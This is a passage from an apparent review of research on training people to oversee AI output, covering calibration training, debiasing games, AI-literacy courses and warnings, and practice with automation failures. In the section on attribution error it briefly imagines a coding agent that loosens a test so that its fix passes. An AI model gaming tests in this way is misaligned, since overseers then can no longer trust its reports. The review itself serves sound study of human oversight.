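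Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found a clearer case of overcorrection. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The course combines quizzes and feedback with two techniques that an operator could easily use. In the equivalent bet test, a person imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000. She can bet that her answer is right, or spin a wheel that wins with a probability equal to her stated confidence. If she says she is 90% sure but would rather spin the wheel, she should lower her number, and if she would rather bet on her answer, she should raise it. In a premortem, she assumes that her answer is wrong, thinks of plausible reasons why, and adjusts her answer.

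The analysts answered two kinds of question about city populations. For the first, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. Their ranges were much too narrow before training, and the course helped considerably. For the second, they judged whether a statement was true, such as that one city was larger than another, and rated their confidence. They were already underconfident on these questions, and the course made them more so.

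After training, the analysts' errors still averaged 19 points, ignoring direction. Their mean bias across the two tasks fell from 21 points of overconfidence to 1 point, but this average is close to zero because overconfidence on one task cancels underconfidence on the other. If Kelly and Mandel had tested only the ranges, the course would also have looked excellent, though not as good as the average makes it look.

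Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and didn't make analysts better at sensing when they were likely to be right. As further evidence, they note that analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other. The course materials may explain some of this, since they contain far more warnings about overconfidence than underconfidence, and in a premortem people look only for reasons to doubt themselves. The study had no untrained comparison group, so taking the test a second time may also have affected the results.

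Some operators may start out underconfident too. Kelly and Mandel cite earlier research in which analysts' forecasts were most underconfident when the pressure to answer for them was probably greatest. An engineer who gets blamed for every bad bill could be under similar pressure. A trainer can easily check for underconfidence by scoring a batch of her judgements before the course.

### Training on one thing and judging another

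In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, the benefits of training carried over modestly to several related kinds of probability judgement and not at all to two others. Practising on trivia might therefore do little to improve someone's professional judgement, even when the questions take the same form.

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested calibration training with 54 current and recent petroleum-engineering students. The students first answered general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, by giving ranges they were 80% sure contained the right answer. Some of them then received a document explaining overconfidence and showing how they had done. On a second general-knowledge test, the share of these students' ranges that contained the answer rose from 42% to 59%, which was still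 far short of 80% but an improvement on the untrained group.

The students then answered questions on petroleum engineering, such as how much stiffer one rock is than another. The trained students' ranges contained the answer 50% of the time, almost exactly as often as the untrained students' ranges did. Babadimas and colleagues point out that 50% is better than the 42% the trained students started with, so some of the skill may have carried over. They don't draw a firm conclusion, and the groups weren't ideal for comparison. Some earlier training in calibration was more common among the untrained students (72%) than the trained ones (40%), and the researchers moved two people into the untrained group after they failed a quiz on the feedback.

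They attribute the weak transfer to the students not recognising the petroleum questions as the same kind of problem. In Kelly and Mandel's study, the analysts' gains on ranges didn't carry over to true-or-false questions, even though both kinds of question were about city populations. Both results suggest that trainers should have operators practise the judgements they will make on the job, such as estimating the probability that a particular agent's fix is correct, rather than rely on trivia questions.

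Some training has helped. Babadimas and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which general-knowledge training reduced people's overconfidence about eyewitness memories, although it didn't improve their calibration more generally. They also cite work from around 1960 in which Adams and Adams trained people on several tasks and found a moderate improvement on a new one. Varied practice may make it easier to see what the tasks have in common.

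Long experience in one field doesn't seem to make people well calibrated in others. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, point to weather forecasters, who are well calibrated about the chance of rain but overconfident about general knowledge.

### Games and videos

Other experiments have tried to reduce specific biases rather than improve calibration. One of these biases, the fundamental attribution error, is close to what operators do when they judge an agent's intentions. It is the tendency to explain what someone did by their character when the situation had a lot to do with it. For example, we might conclude that a person who snaps at a colleague is rude, when they may have just had terrible news.

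Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single session could reduce this error and five other biases. Their first experiment covered the fundamental attribution error, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than other people). People in Pittsburgh took a test of bias and then either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The video explained each bias, acted out examples and suggested ways to avoid it. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out the biases. After each level, they saw how biased their decisions had been and then did practice problems with immediate feedback.

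Of the 243 people who finished the laboratory session, 196 took another test online eight weeks later. The game cut their overall bias score by 46% at first and by 35% at follow-up. The video cut it by 19% at first and by 20% at follow-up. In a second experiment, which covered three other biases and followed up after 12 weeks, the game cut bias by 32% and then 24%, and the video cut it by 26% and then 19%.

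Morewedge and colleagues report effects on the fundamental attribution error as d, the size of the average change relative to how much the change varied between people. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The game's effect was 1.12 immediately and 0.72 after eight weeks, while the video's was 0.38 immediately and 0.52 after eight weeks. So an hour or less of training can change how people habitually explain behaviour, and much of the change can last two months.

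A quiz on the course material may be a poor test of whether training has made operators less biased. In the first experiment, the researchers also measured how well people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. Immediately after training, those who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 and those who had played the game scored 59, yet the players gave less biased answers. Making errors and seeing the results may have helped more than learning to name the biases, but the game was also about twice as long as the video, so the experiment can't isolate the benefit of personal feedback.

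One weakness of these experiments is that participants knew what the researchers hoped to see, because they took a bias test, had a lesson on those same biases and then took a similar test. Psychologists call the result a demand effect. The experiments also had no untrained group, so they can't show how much people would have improved just by taking the test again. The literature review in *Developing expert political judgment* describes a similar problem with training research in general, which is that one-off experiments can't distinguish lasting gains from training that "briefly cued better thinking."

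Morewedge and colleagues retested players eight weeks after the game, when any hint from the laboratory should have faded, although participants still knew they were in the same study. The test covered six forms of confirmation bias, only three of which the game had taught. Players improved about as much on the three untaught forms, with an effect of 0.79 immediately after the game and 0.65 at the follow-up. That's hard to explain if they had only memorised the answers to practice problems, but a player who had worked out that the researchers wanted less confirmation bias might have done just as well.

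### A business case that nobody announced

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that people would apply this sort of training outside the laboratory, where nothing reminds them to. In a 2018 interview he said that for most people, "in the heat of argument, the rules go out the window." Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge designed an experiment to address this doubt in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019).

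Researchers offered the missing-neighbour game to graduate business students at HEC Paris, who signed up for sessions over a 20-day period. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their regular courses. Different staff ran the two activities, the case wasn't on the syllabus, and nobody mentioned any connection. Students who happened to play the game before the case formed the trained group, and those who hadn't played it yet formed the untrained group.

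In the case, each student ran a car-racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. The potential winnings made racing attractive, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and the other showed the temperatures of races without failures. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

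Of the 182 trained students, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 untrained students. Accounts of the experiment give different figures for this reduction. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the journal's page gives 19%. Many other copies give 29%, including a printed version and the accepted manuscript, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*. An article for general readers by the same researchers, Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024), in *Rewiring decision-making*, also gives 29%.

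The correct figure is 19%. The gap between 72.2% and 58.8% is 13.4 percentage points, which is 18.6% of 72.2%. The versions that give 29% have the same two percentages in their results, so the mistake is in the summary. About 13 fewer students in every 100 made the wrong decision, though most of the trained students still raced. Given the group sizes, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 25 points.

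Since students chose their own sessions, better decision makers might have signed up earlier. To check this, Sellier and colleagues controlled for grades, admission-test scores and a test of reflective thinking, and the effect remained. They also compared only the 50 students who had played the game within a day before or after the case, who were presumably more alike. In this group, half of the trained students chose to race, compared with 86% of the untrained ones. These checks make it less likely that early sign-ups explain the whole result, though random assignment would have been better.

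It's less clear how long the effect lasted. Of the students who trained up to 11 days before the case, 57% raced, compared with 63% of those who trained 43 to 52 days before it. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups. But the second group had only 57 students, and on its own its 63% isn't clearly different from the untrained students' 72% either.

The experiment largely rules out demand effects, because students had no reason to think anyone was testing them for bias and the test looked nothing like the training. Overcorrection is harder to rule out. In their 2024 article, Sellier and colleagues reply that trained students made the better choice more often, so the training helped them. That is true of this case, but the better choice, withdrawing, was also the cautious one. Students who had merely become more nervous would have withdrawn more often too,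 like the suspicious operator in the earlier example.

Sellier and colleagues tested whether lower confidence explained the effect of training. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but controlling for confidence didn't remove the effect. This is useful evidence that training did more than make students cautious, although confidence in a decision isn't the same as willingness to take risks. The students' written reasons are also ambiguous. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07 for untrained students), but they didn't give significantly more arguments against it or pay more attention to temperature, the fact on which the right answer depended.

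A better test would have included a second version of the case in which the graphs showed that the engine was safe in the cold. A student with better judgement would then have raced, while a merely nervous one would still have withdrawn.

### From trivia and racing cars to AI agents

An overconfident operator would probably become better calibrated after a few hours of judging an agent's outputs and seeing her results. Several research teams have found that performance feedback reduces overconfidence, which is good evidence by the standards of the field. The training would also take little effort to try. General courses on bias seem less promising, because the petroleum engineers and the intelligence analysts had trouble applying what they learned even to a slightly different test.

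However, none of these experiments involved judging somebody else's work. In the trivia studies, people stated their confidence in answers they had chosen themselves. When the engineer says she is 95% sure that a fix is right, she is combining her opinion of the agent with her opinion of her own checking. If only 80% of the fixes she rates this way turn out to be right, a calibration graph will show that she is overconfident but not which opinion is at fault. A trainer could find out by asking for one probability before she opens the files and another after she has read them. The first mostly reflects what she thinks of the agent, and the difference between the two shows how much she thinks she learned from checking.

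Operators would also find it harder to learn from feedback on agents. Students got about four in ten of the hard art slides wrong, so they had plenty of mistakes to learn from. An agent that is right 95% of the time makes about 10 mistakes in 200 outputs, so an operator would see few examples of any particular kind of fault. An agent also usually states in a summary that its fix works, whereas the art slides came with no confident argument for a particular answer.

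The training on the fundamental attribution error needs the most care when applied to agents. It teaches observers to give more weight to the situation, which corrects a known tendency to give it too little when judging people. These experiments did not establish that operators make the same mistake about agents. If the billing agent loosened a test, it may have had an instruction it couldn't otherwise satisfy, or it may loosen tests whenever they get in its way. An operator who had learned always to blame the situation would miss the second possibility. The game's advice to look for other explanations is still useful if she then reruns the task without the impossible instruction to see which explanation is right.

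## Courses and warnings about how AI works and fails

The easiest way to train operators is to tell them how AI works and fails, because nobody has to build an answer key or score anyone's judgements. A company could give its engineers a talk on how language models work, a list of known failures, or a line under every summary saying that the agent can make mistakes. A half-hour lecture made Stone and Opel's students better at dating art, so this kind of teaching can work. But that lecture covered what to look for in each picture, while most courses on AI cover how models work in general and why people should be careful.

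### An early verdict

Researchers were already pessimistic about this kind of training before language models. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people working with automated systems and decision aids. They concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices and can't be prevented by training or instructions, and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency.

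Their explanation was that operators become complacent when several tasks compete for their attention. An operator who knows that a system can fail may still miss a failure while she is busy with another task. If that's right, a lecture would only repeat what she already knows, without reducing her workload.

The verdict is a little stronger than some of the evidence. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gave people different instructions before they monitored an automated system, alone or in pairs. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. So "can't prevent" is fair if it means "can't eliminate", but reducing one kind of error is still worthwhile. An engineer with this training might be quicker to question a summary that recommends a bad change, but she would be no more likely to think of the annual plans if the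 summary left them out.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

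Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with the usual references. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to the trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them.

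Doctors offered unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 20. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on each flawed case would be about 28 points. Doctors could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

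The size of the gap depends somewhat on the scoring. A doctor's top diagnosis earned up to 18 points, while most other parts of the answer earned one point each. An earlier registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis only 2 points. The flawed advice hurt top diagnoses by 18 points and the overall score by 14, so the original weights would probably have produced a smaller gap.

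The trial can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every doctor in it had taken the training. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or far more. The result does show that trained doctors still do worse when the advice is wrong, so training is not a complete safeguard. To measure the effect of the course, researchers would need both trained and untrained doctors, with some of each receiving flawed advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 AI-trained doctors by the same research group, says it is unknown whether such training improves diagnosis when doctors can use a language model.

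Some of the 14-point gap may reflect a lack of good advice rather than automation bias, because the comparison group received good advice on the same three cases and no group worked without ChatGPT. Suppose a doctor would score 70% on a case by herself and 90% with good advice. If she notices that a recommendation is wrong and ignores it, she scores 70%. The comparison counts this as a 20-point loss, although she judged the AI correctly. The published scores don't separate these two effects, and they don't show how often doctors rejected sound recommendations.

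### Consultants who learned to write prompts

An older experiment included an untrained group, which the doctors' trial lacked. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business case designed to be beyond GPT-4's ability. Some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after an introduction to prompt engineering, which means wording requests to get good answers from a model.

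About 84% of the consultants without AI got the case right, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4 and about 60% of those who also had the training.

One plausible reason is that the course taught people to get more out of the model, so they came to expect more from it. If so, the training caused over-attribution of competence. GPT-4 is long out of date and this was one business case, so the figures are weak evidence of where today's agents fail. But many companies still teach prompting as their AI training. An engineer who learns to write better requests may get better fixes on average and still be worse at noticing the bad ones.

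The case couldn't reveal under-reliance, because the model's answer was usually wrong and consultants lost nothing by ignoring it. On other tasks within GPT-4's ability, consultants who used it produced better work than those who didn't. A course that scared consultants away from using the model would have seemed effective on the hard case but made their work on the other tasks worse.

### Warnings

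*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people handle false or doubtful AI output, including the consultant experiment. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but adding one may not be enough to correct a course that makes people too trusting.

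In one of these studies, Kıyak and colleagues showed some medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The notice didn't change how the students used its advice on diagnoses. According to *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, which discusses the trial, the students already gave this advice less weight than people usually give advice, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that their trust was too low for the notice to reduce it much further. Warnings like this are meant to prevent overreliance, so they don't help students who already rely on the advice too little.

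Stronger warnings can make people perform worse. Peters and Scharlau had people classify images with help from an AI system whose advice got worse during the experiment. TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, reports that telling people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to reduce it.

A small experiment in Estonia shows the problem most clearly, because it counted both how often students accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave 36 final-year school students one of two texts. The shorter text introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The longer one also explained how ChatGPT works and its limitations, with screenshots of its errors and tips for using it well. The students then solved eight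 maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were right and four were wrong.

Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right ones, compared with 19%, and that difference was statistically significant. Counting both kinds of mistake, they averaged 3.4 per eight puzzles, compared with 3.0 in the other group. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 0.4 for those who read the longer text and 0.7 for the others. The result was roughly the same for the hypothetical engineer whose manager told everyone to trust the agent less, except that she did catch more bad fixes.

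With 36 students, the true effect on over-reliance could plausibly be anything from 27 points lower to 13 points higher, so the text may have helped with that too. The answer format also inflated under-reliance. When a student declined ChatGPT's recommendation, the researchers removed it from the list and she chose from four other answers. If she had declined a correct recommendation because she wanted to work the puzzle out herself, she could not return to it. The experiment therefore counted wanting to check as rejection, whereas an engineer can check a fix and then accept it.

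Reading about AI's failures doesn't always make people reject good answers. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

### Playing the part of a language model

Perhaps people need to experience how a model works instead of reading about it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a game in which the player takes the role of a language model in training. The player first predicts the next word of a text, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of writing. Then she answers questions by imitating sample answers. Finally, she chooses between two acceptable answers and earns a reward for picking the one people would prefer. After each choice, her score changes and she sees a short explanation.

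Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then interacted with an AI system that tried to influence them by asking for a donation to Save the Children, asking for money without stating a cause, or recommending hotels while promoting certain "featured" ones.

Players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, while viewers rated theirs at 51.4. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the game had no clear effect on trust beyond that of the video. But players were harder to persuade. Their odds of paying, or of choosing a promoted hotel, were 42% lower than the viewers' odds, so if half the viewers had gone along with the AI, about 37% of the players would have. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from almost nothing to two thirds.

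This is a change in behaviour, which most literacy courses can't show. It's less clear that the change was an improvement, because persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal and the hotel booking, which Fan and colleagues themselves classed as ethical. Refusing fraudulent requests is good judgement, but refusing every request would only match Training A in the earlier example. Fan and colleagues reply that among people who did pay, players gave more than viewers to the charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the AI that gave no cause ($43 compared with $61). That pattern is consistent with players being better at telling the requests apart, but it covers only the people who paid, and the game may have changed which people did.

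The donation and hotel tasks also have no right answer, so nobody could count how often players wrongly refused. LLMimic taught players about persuasion itself, including how models use emotional appeals, shortly before they met the persuasive AI. Having just seen these tactics may have helped them more than knowing how a model learns to predict words.

### Knowledge, trust and behaviour

In the LLMimic results, knowledge rose, trust fell in both groups, and behaviour changed in only one group. Studies of AI courses often measure just one of these outcomes, and a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in another.

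Even knowledge of AI can be hard to improve. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) compared interactive lessons on AI with the same material as text and with no lesson, using 605 participants. The interactive lessons raised scores on topics such as fairness. Results on language models were mixed, and some scores fell in all three groups. Once the researchers accounted for prior knowledge, people who had received no lesson didn't score significantly lower overall than those who had.

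Telling people about a system's limits can also have little effect on their trust in it. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, one of five groups learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction. After the researchers controlled for participants' general tendency to trust AI and other differences, this disclosure did not significantly change scores on a general trust questionnaire. It did affect ratings of individual predictions, but not consistently. When the researchers compared those ratings with six measures of how good the AI was, the group that learned about the limits differed from the group that learned least on three measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy.

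Seeing 15 cases didn't steadily improve participants' calibration either, which is less surprising given that they didn't find out which predictions were right. They also never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the study couldn't measure over-reliance or under-reliance.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) examined the decisions of 185 second-year medical students after an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five students became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 didn't change in accuracy. Both the students who improved and those who got worse reported more influence from the AI than the students whose accuracy didn't change. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether their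 answers had improved.

As with the doctors in Pakistan, everyone had received the lecture, so its effect is unknown. Some of the 94 may have rejected good advice, and others may already have had the right diagnosis. We can't distinguish these cases from the change in accuracy.

An Australian trial found a more selective change. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, researchers showed adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions, and compared them with a control group. Both the animation and image groups knew more about ChatGPT afterwards and trusted it less. They were also less willing to ask it questions that would normally need a clinician, rating their intention to do so at an average of 2.4 out of 5 after the animation and 2.7 after the images, compared with 3.1 in the control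 group. Their willingness to ask low-risk questions didn't change, though a general loss of trust would probably have reduced that too. The trial measured only intentions about hypothetical questions, and people are often less careful in practice than they intend to be.

| Study | Knowledge | Stated trust | Behaviour | Rejection of right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Lower scores with flawed advice; no untrained group | Not reported |
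| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Fewer right answers after prompt training | Not measured on the hard case |
| Puppart and Aru | Self-rated knowledge up for how ChatGPT works and how to use it, not for its limits | Not measured | No clear change in accepting wrong answers | Measured; rose from 19% to 37% |
| Fan and colleagues | Self-rated literacy up | Down equally in both groups | Fewer people persuaded | Not measured |
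| Zhao and colleagues | Mixed for language models | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Ventura and colleagues | Not the outcome | Small, inconsistent effect | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hayden and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | 65 students better, 26 worse; no comparison group | Not reported |
| *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* | Up | Down | Intentions only | Not measured, though low-risk use didn't fall |

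### Telling operators where an agent fails

Specific information is more promising. Blanchard and colleagues single out an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of where a particular AI system tended to fail. People got better at spotting its errors and relied on it more appropriately across three kinds of task. In a 2021 experiment that Puppart and Aru cite, Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance with a short text warning that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data. They later studied broader lessons in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022).

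Unlike a general warning, a specific one helps the engineer see which fixes to doubt. For example, "The agent often gets annual plans wrong when it can't open the contracts folder" might apply to six of the agent's 100 fixes. She can check those six and accept the rest with less checking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes something similar for the public, plain reports on how a model can be expected to behave, which might correct how people generalise from one answer to another. The drawback is that someone has to find out where the agent fails and keep the list up to date, because a list that was right for one version could make operators doubt the next version for no reason.

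Operators also have to act on what they know. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. The workshop explained how language models work and fail. Pupils then predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

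Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% among pupils who hadn't. They accepted 74% of the good prompts, compared with 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. So the workshop seems to have made them more selective mainly about poor prompts. After accepting a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. Their final answers were slightly better, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. Their sensitivity (d′) in telling good prompts from poor ones was also higher, at 0.53 compared with 0.28, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

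Clerc and colleagues also found that untrained pupils scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they used it. Trained pupils' scores did not drop in this way, presumably because they knew what a prompt had to contain. Similarly, an engineer who can repair a fix properly loses less by rejecting a good one, though she still loses time.

Questionnaires would have missed most of this. The pupils' answers about AI barely changed after the workshop, and neither those answers nor their ratings of their own thinking skills predicted how they behaved or how well they did. This is a reason to be cautious about LLMimic's gain in self-rated literacy.

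The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the trained pupils may have been better at science to begin with. The pupils also judged prompts more than finished work, although finished work is most of what an operator sees. Because the workshop combined explanation with practice on a live model, the experiment can't show whether explanation alone would have had any effect.

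## Letting operators meet an agent's failures during training

Operators learn more from working with an agent until it fails than from being told that it sometimes fails. People who have experienced a failure check an automated system more carefully than people who have only heard a warning, though they mostly check the part that failed. When a task gives them nothing to check the system's advice against, experiencing failures may just make them quicker to reject good advice.

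### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

The clearest evidence comes from a laboratory in Berlin, where engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, which left less time for checking.

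In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some trainees to rare failures of an automated decision aid. These trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, but still not completely. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test.

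In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) noted that trainees in their group's earlier work who had met wrong diagnoses became more careful with diagnoses but no more watchful while the aid was silent. They therefore tested the effect of missed alarms. Their 24 students, one of whom they later excluded, first learned to find and repair faults without help. On another day, the students practised with the aid on ten faults, after the researchers had warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly for half of the students but missed two of the ten faults for the other half, who received feedback from an experimenter every 20 minutes to make sure they had noticed the misses.

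In the test, 14 faults occurred over 100 minutes. The aid handled most of them correctly but missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

Students who had experienced missed alarms in training looked at the system's readings 19 times a minute during quiet periods, while those who had only been warned about them looked 14 times. When the aid missed the tenth fault, 18% of the students who had experienced misses failed to react in time, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. By the thirteenth fault the gap had almost closed (18% and 22%), presumably because both groups had by then experienced a miss.

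None of this helped with the wrong diagnosis. Both groups had been checking about 60% of the readings relevant to confirming a diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted the wrong one, with no real difference between the groups. The aid had already missed two faults in the same session. The students had learned that its alarm could fail, but this apparently didn't make them doubt its diagnoses.

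With 23 students, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest carry-over from one function to the other. But the earlier work showed the same separation in reverse, which makes the result more believable. Bahner and colleagues consider this narrowness desirable, because an operator should trust each function only as far as it deserves. Because of this narrowness, training also has to include failures of every function, as they recommend.

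A coding agent also has several functions. It writes the fix, flags doubtful cases and reports what it did. If the Berlin result carries over, an engineer who saw only faulty fixes in training may read every line of code and still assume there are no doubtful cases because the summary doesn't mention any.

### What one failure changes

Everyone in the missed-alarm experiment heard the same warning, but it did little on its own. Two feedback loops proposed by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) in *Misuse of automation* may explain why. Each time the aid is right, the operator trusts it more and puts less effort into checking. Skipping checks does no harm while the aid keeps being right, so she skips more of them. A failure has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one. A warning is given before the operator starts using the aid, and every correct diagnosis afterwards makes it seem less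 relevant.

They tested this with 88 students, all of whom had practised with the aid when it was working correctly and heard that it wasn't perfect. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the working session was wrong. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail accepted this diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The early failure came at the start of the work, not in training, so it resembles a fault that a trainer plants on an engineer's first day with an agent.

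The early failure also reduced students' stated trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking didn't slacken as their trust returned. Over two hours, they looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% among students who hadn't seen a failure. A trust questionnaire at the end would have wrongly indicated that the lesson had worn off. Two hours is short, though, and Manzey and colleagues point out that habits like these normally develop over months or years.

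Students didn't always catch a wrong diagnosis even when they opened the right readings. Of the 11 who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading that contradicted it, and 4 of those 5 couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to check it. Students who caught the error had spent much longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it had spent no extra time.

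A trainer who only records which files an engineer opened could credit her with checks she didn't make. The trainer would learn more by asking her, before she accepts or rejects the fix, what refund an annual customer should get and what the new code would pay.

### When seeing failures backfires

In Berlin, a careful student could always check whether the aid was right, because the readings clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis. Much AI advice is harder to check. For example, researchers ask people to decide whether a hotel review came from a real guest or from someone paid to imagine a stay. People are bad at this, while a simple model gets about 86% of reviews right.

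Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried to teach people the patterns the model had found. Fake reviews of Chicago hotels, for instance, often mention "Chicago" because people imagining a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. Some trainees read a list of guidelines. Others judged ten reviews and, after each one, saw the right answer, the model's answer and the words that had most influenced the model's answer. A third group did both. Trainees then judged new reviews without help and got about 60% right. They did better than untrained people, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the five versions of the course. Trainees liked the combination of guidelines and examples best, and 90% called it useful, although its benefit could have been due to chance.

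The model happened to be right about all ten practice reviews in the course, so trainees never saw it fail and couldn't learn from the examples when to doubt it.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) showed people far more failures. Its 234 participants judged ten reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right about eight of them. Three of the four groups then did a debugging exercise on eight more reviews, four of which the AI got wrong. They corrected the words that the AI had highlighted as evidence, said whether its advice was right, and got feedback. The fourth group, a control, judged the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback. Everyone then judged another ten reviews, and the AI was again right about eight.

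The exercise was meant to help trainees rely on the AI appropriately, but afterwards they relied on it too little more often. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its advice 62% of the time before the exercise and 70% afterwards. They also got no better at resisting bad advice. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64% of the time before and 61% afterwards. Their overall accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, though they could have scored 80% by copying the AI.

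The exercise may not have caused this decline, because the changes didn't differ significantly between the trained groups and the control group, but there was no sign of a benefit. Before the exercise, participants guessed on average that the AI was right on six reviews in ten, when it was right on about eight. They already underestimated it, and most of them then took a course in which it failed half the time. A trainer can avoid this mistake by first asking operators to estimate how often the AI is right.

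The more often people see a tool fail, the less they want to use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

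These bids seem low, and they barely reflect how well the tool performed. If it had kept succeeding at the rate each group had seen, each attempt would have been worth 45 cents to the first group and 25 cents to the last, but their bids differed by only 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own prompts, and some may have doubted their ability or disliked the risk.

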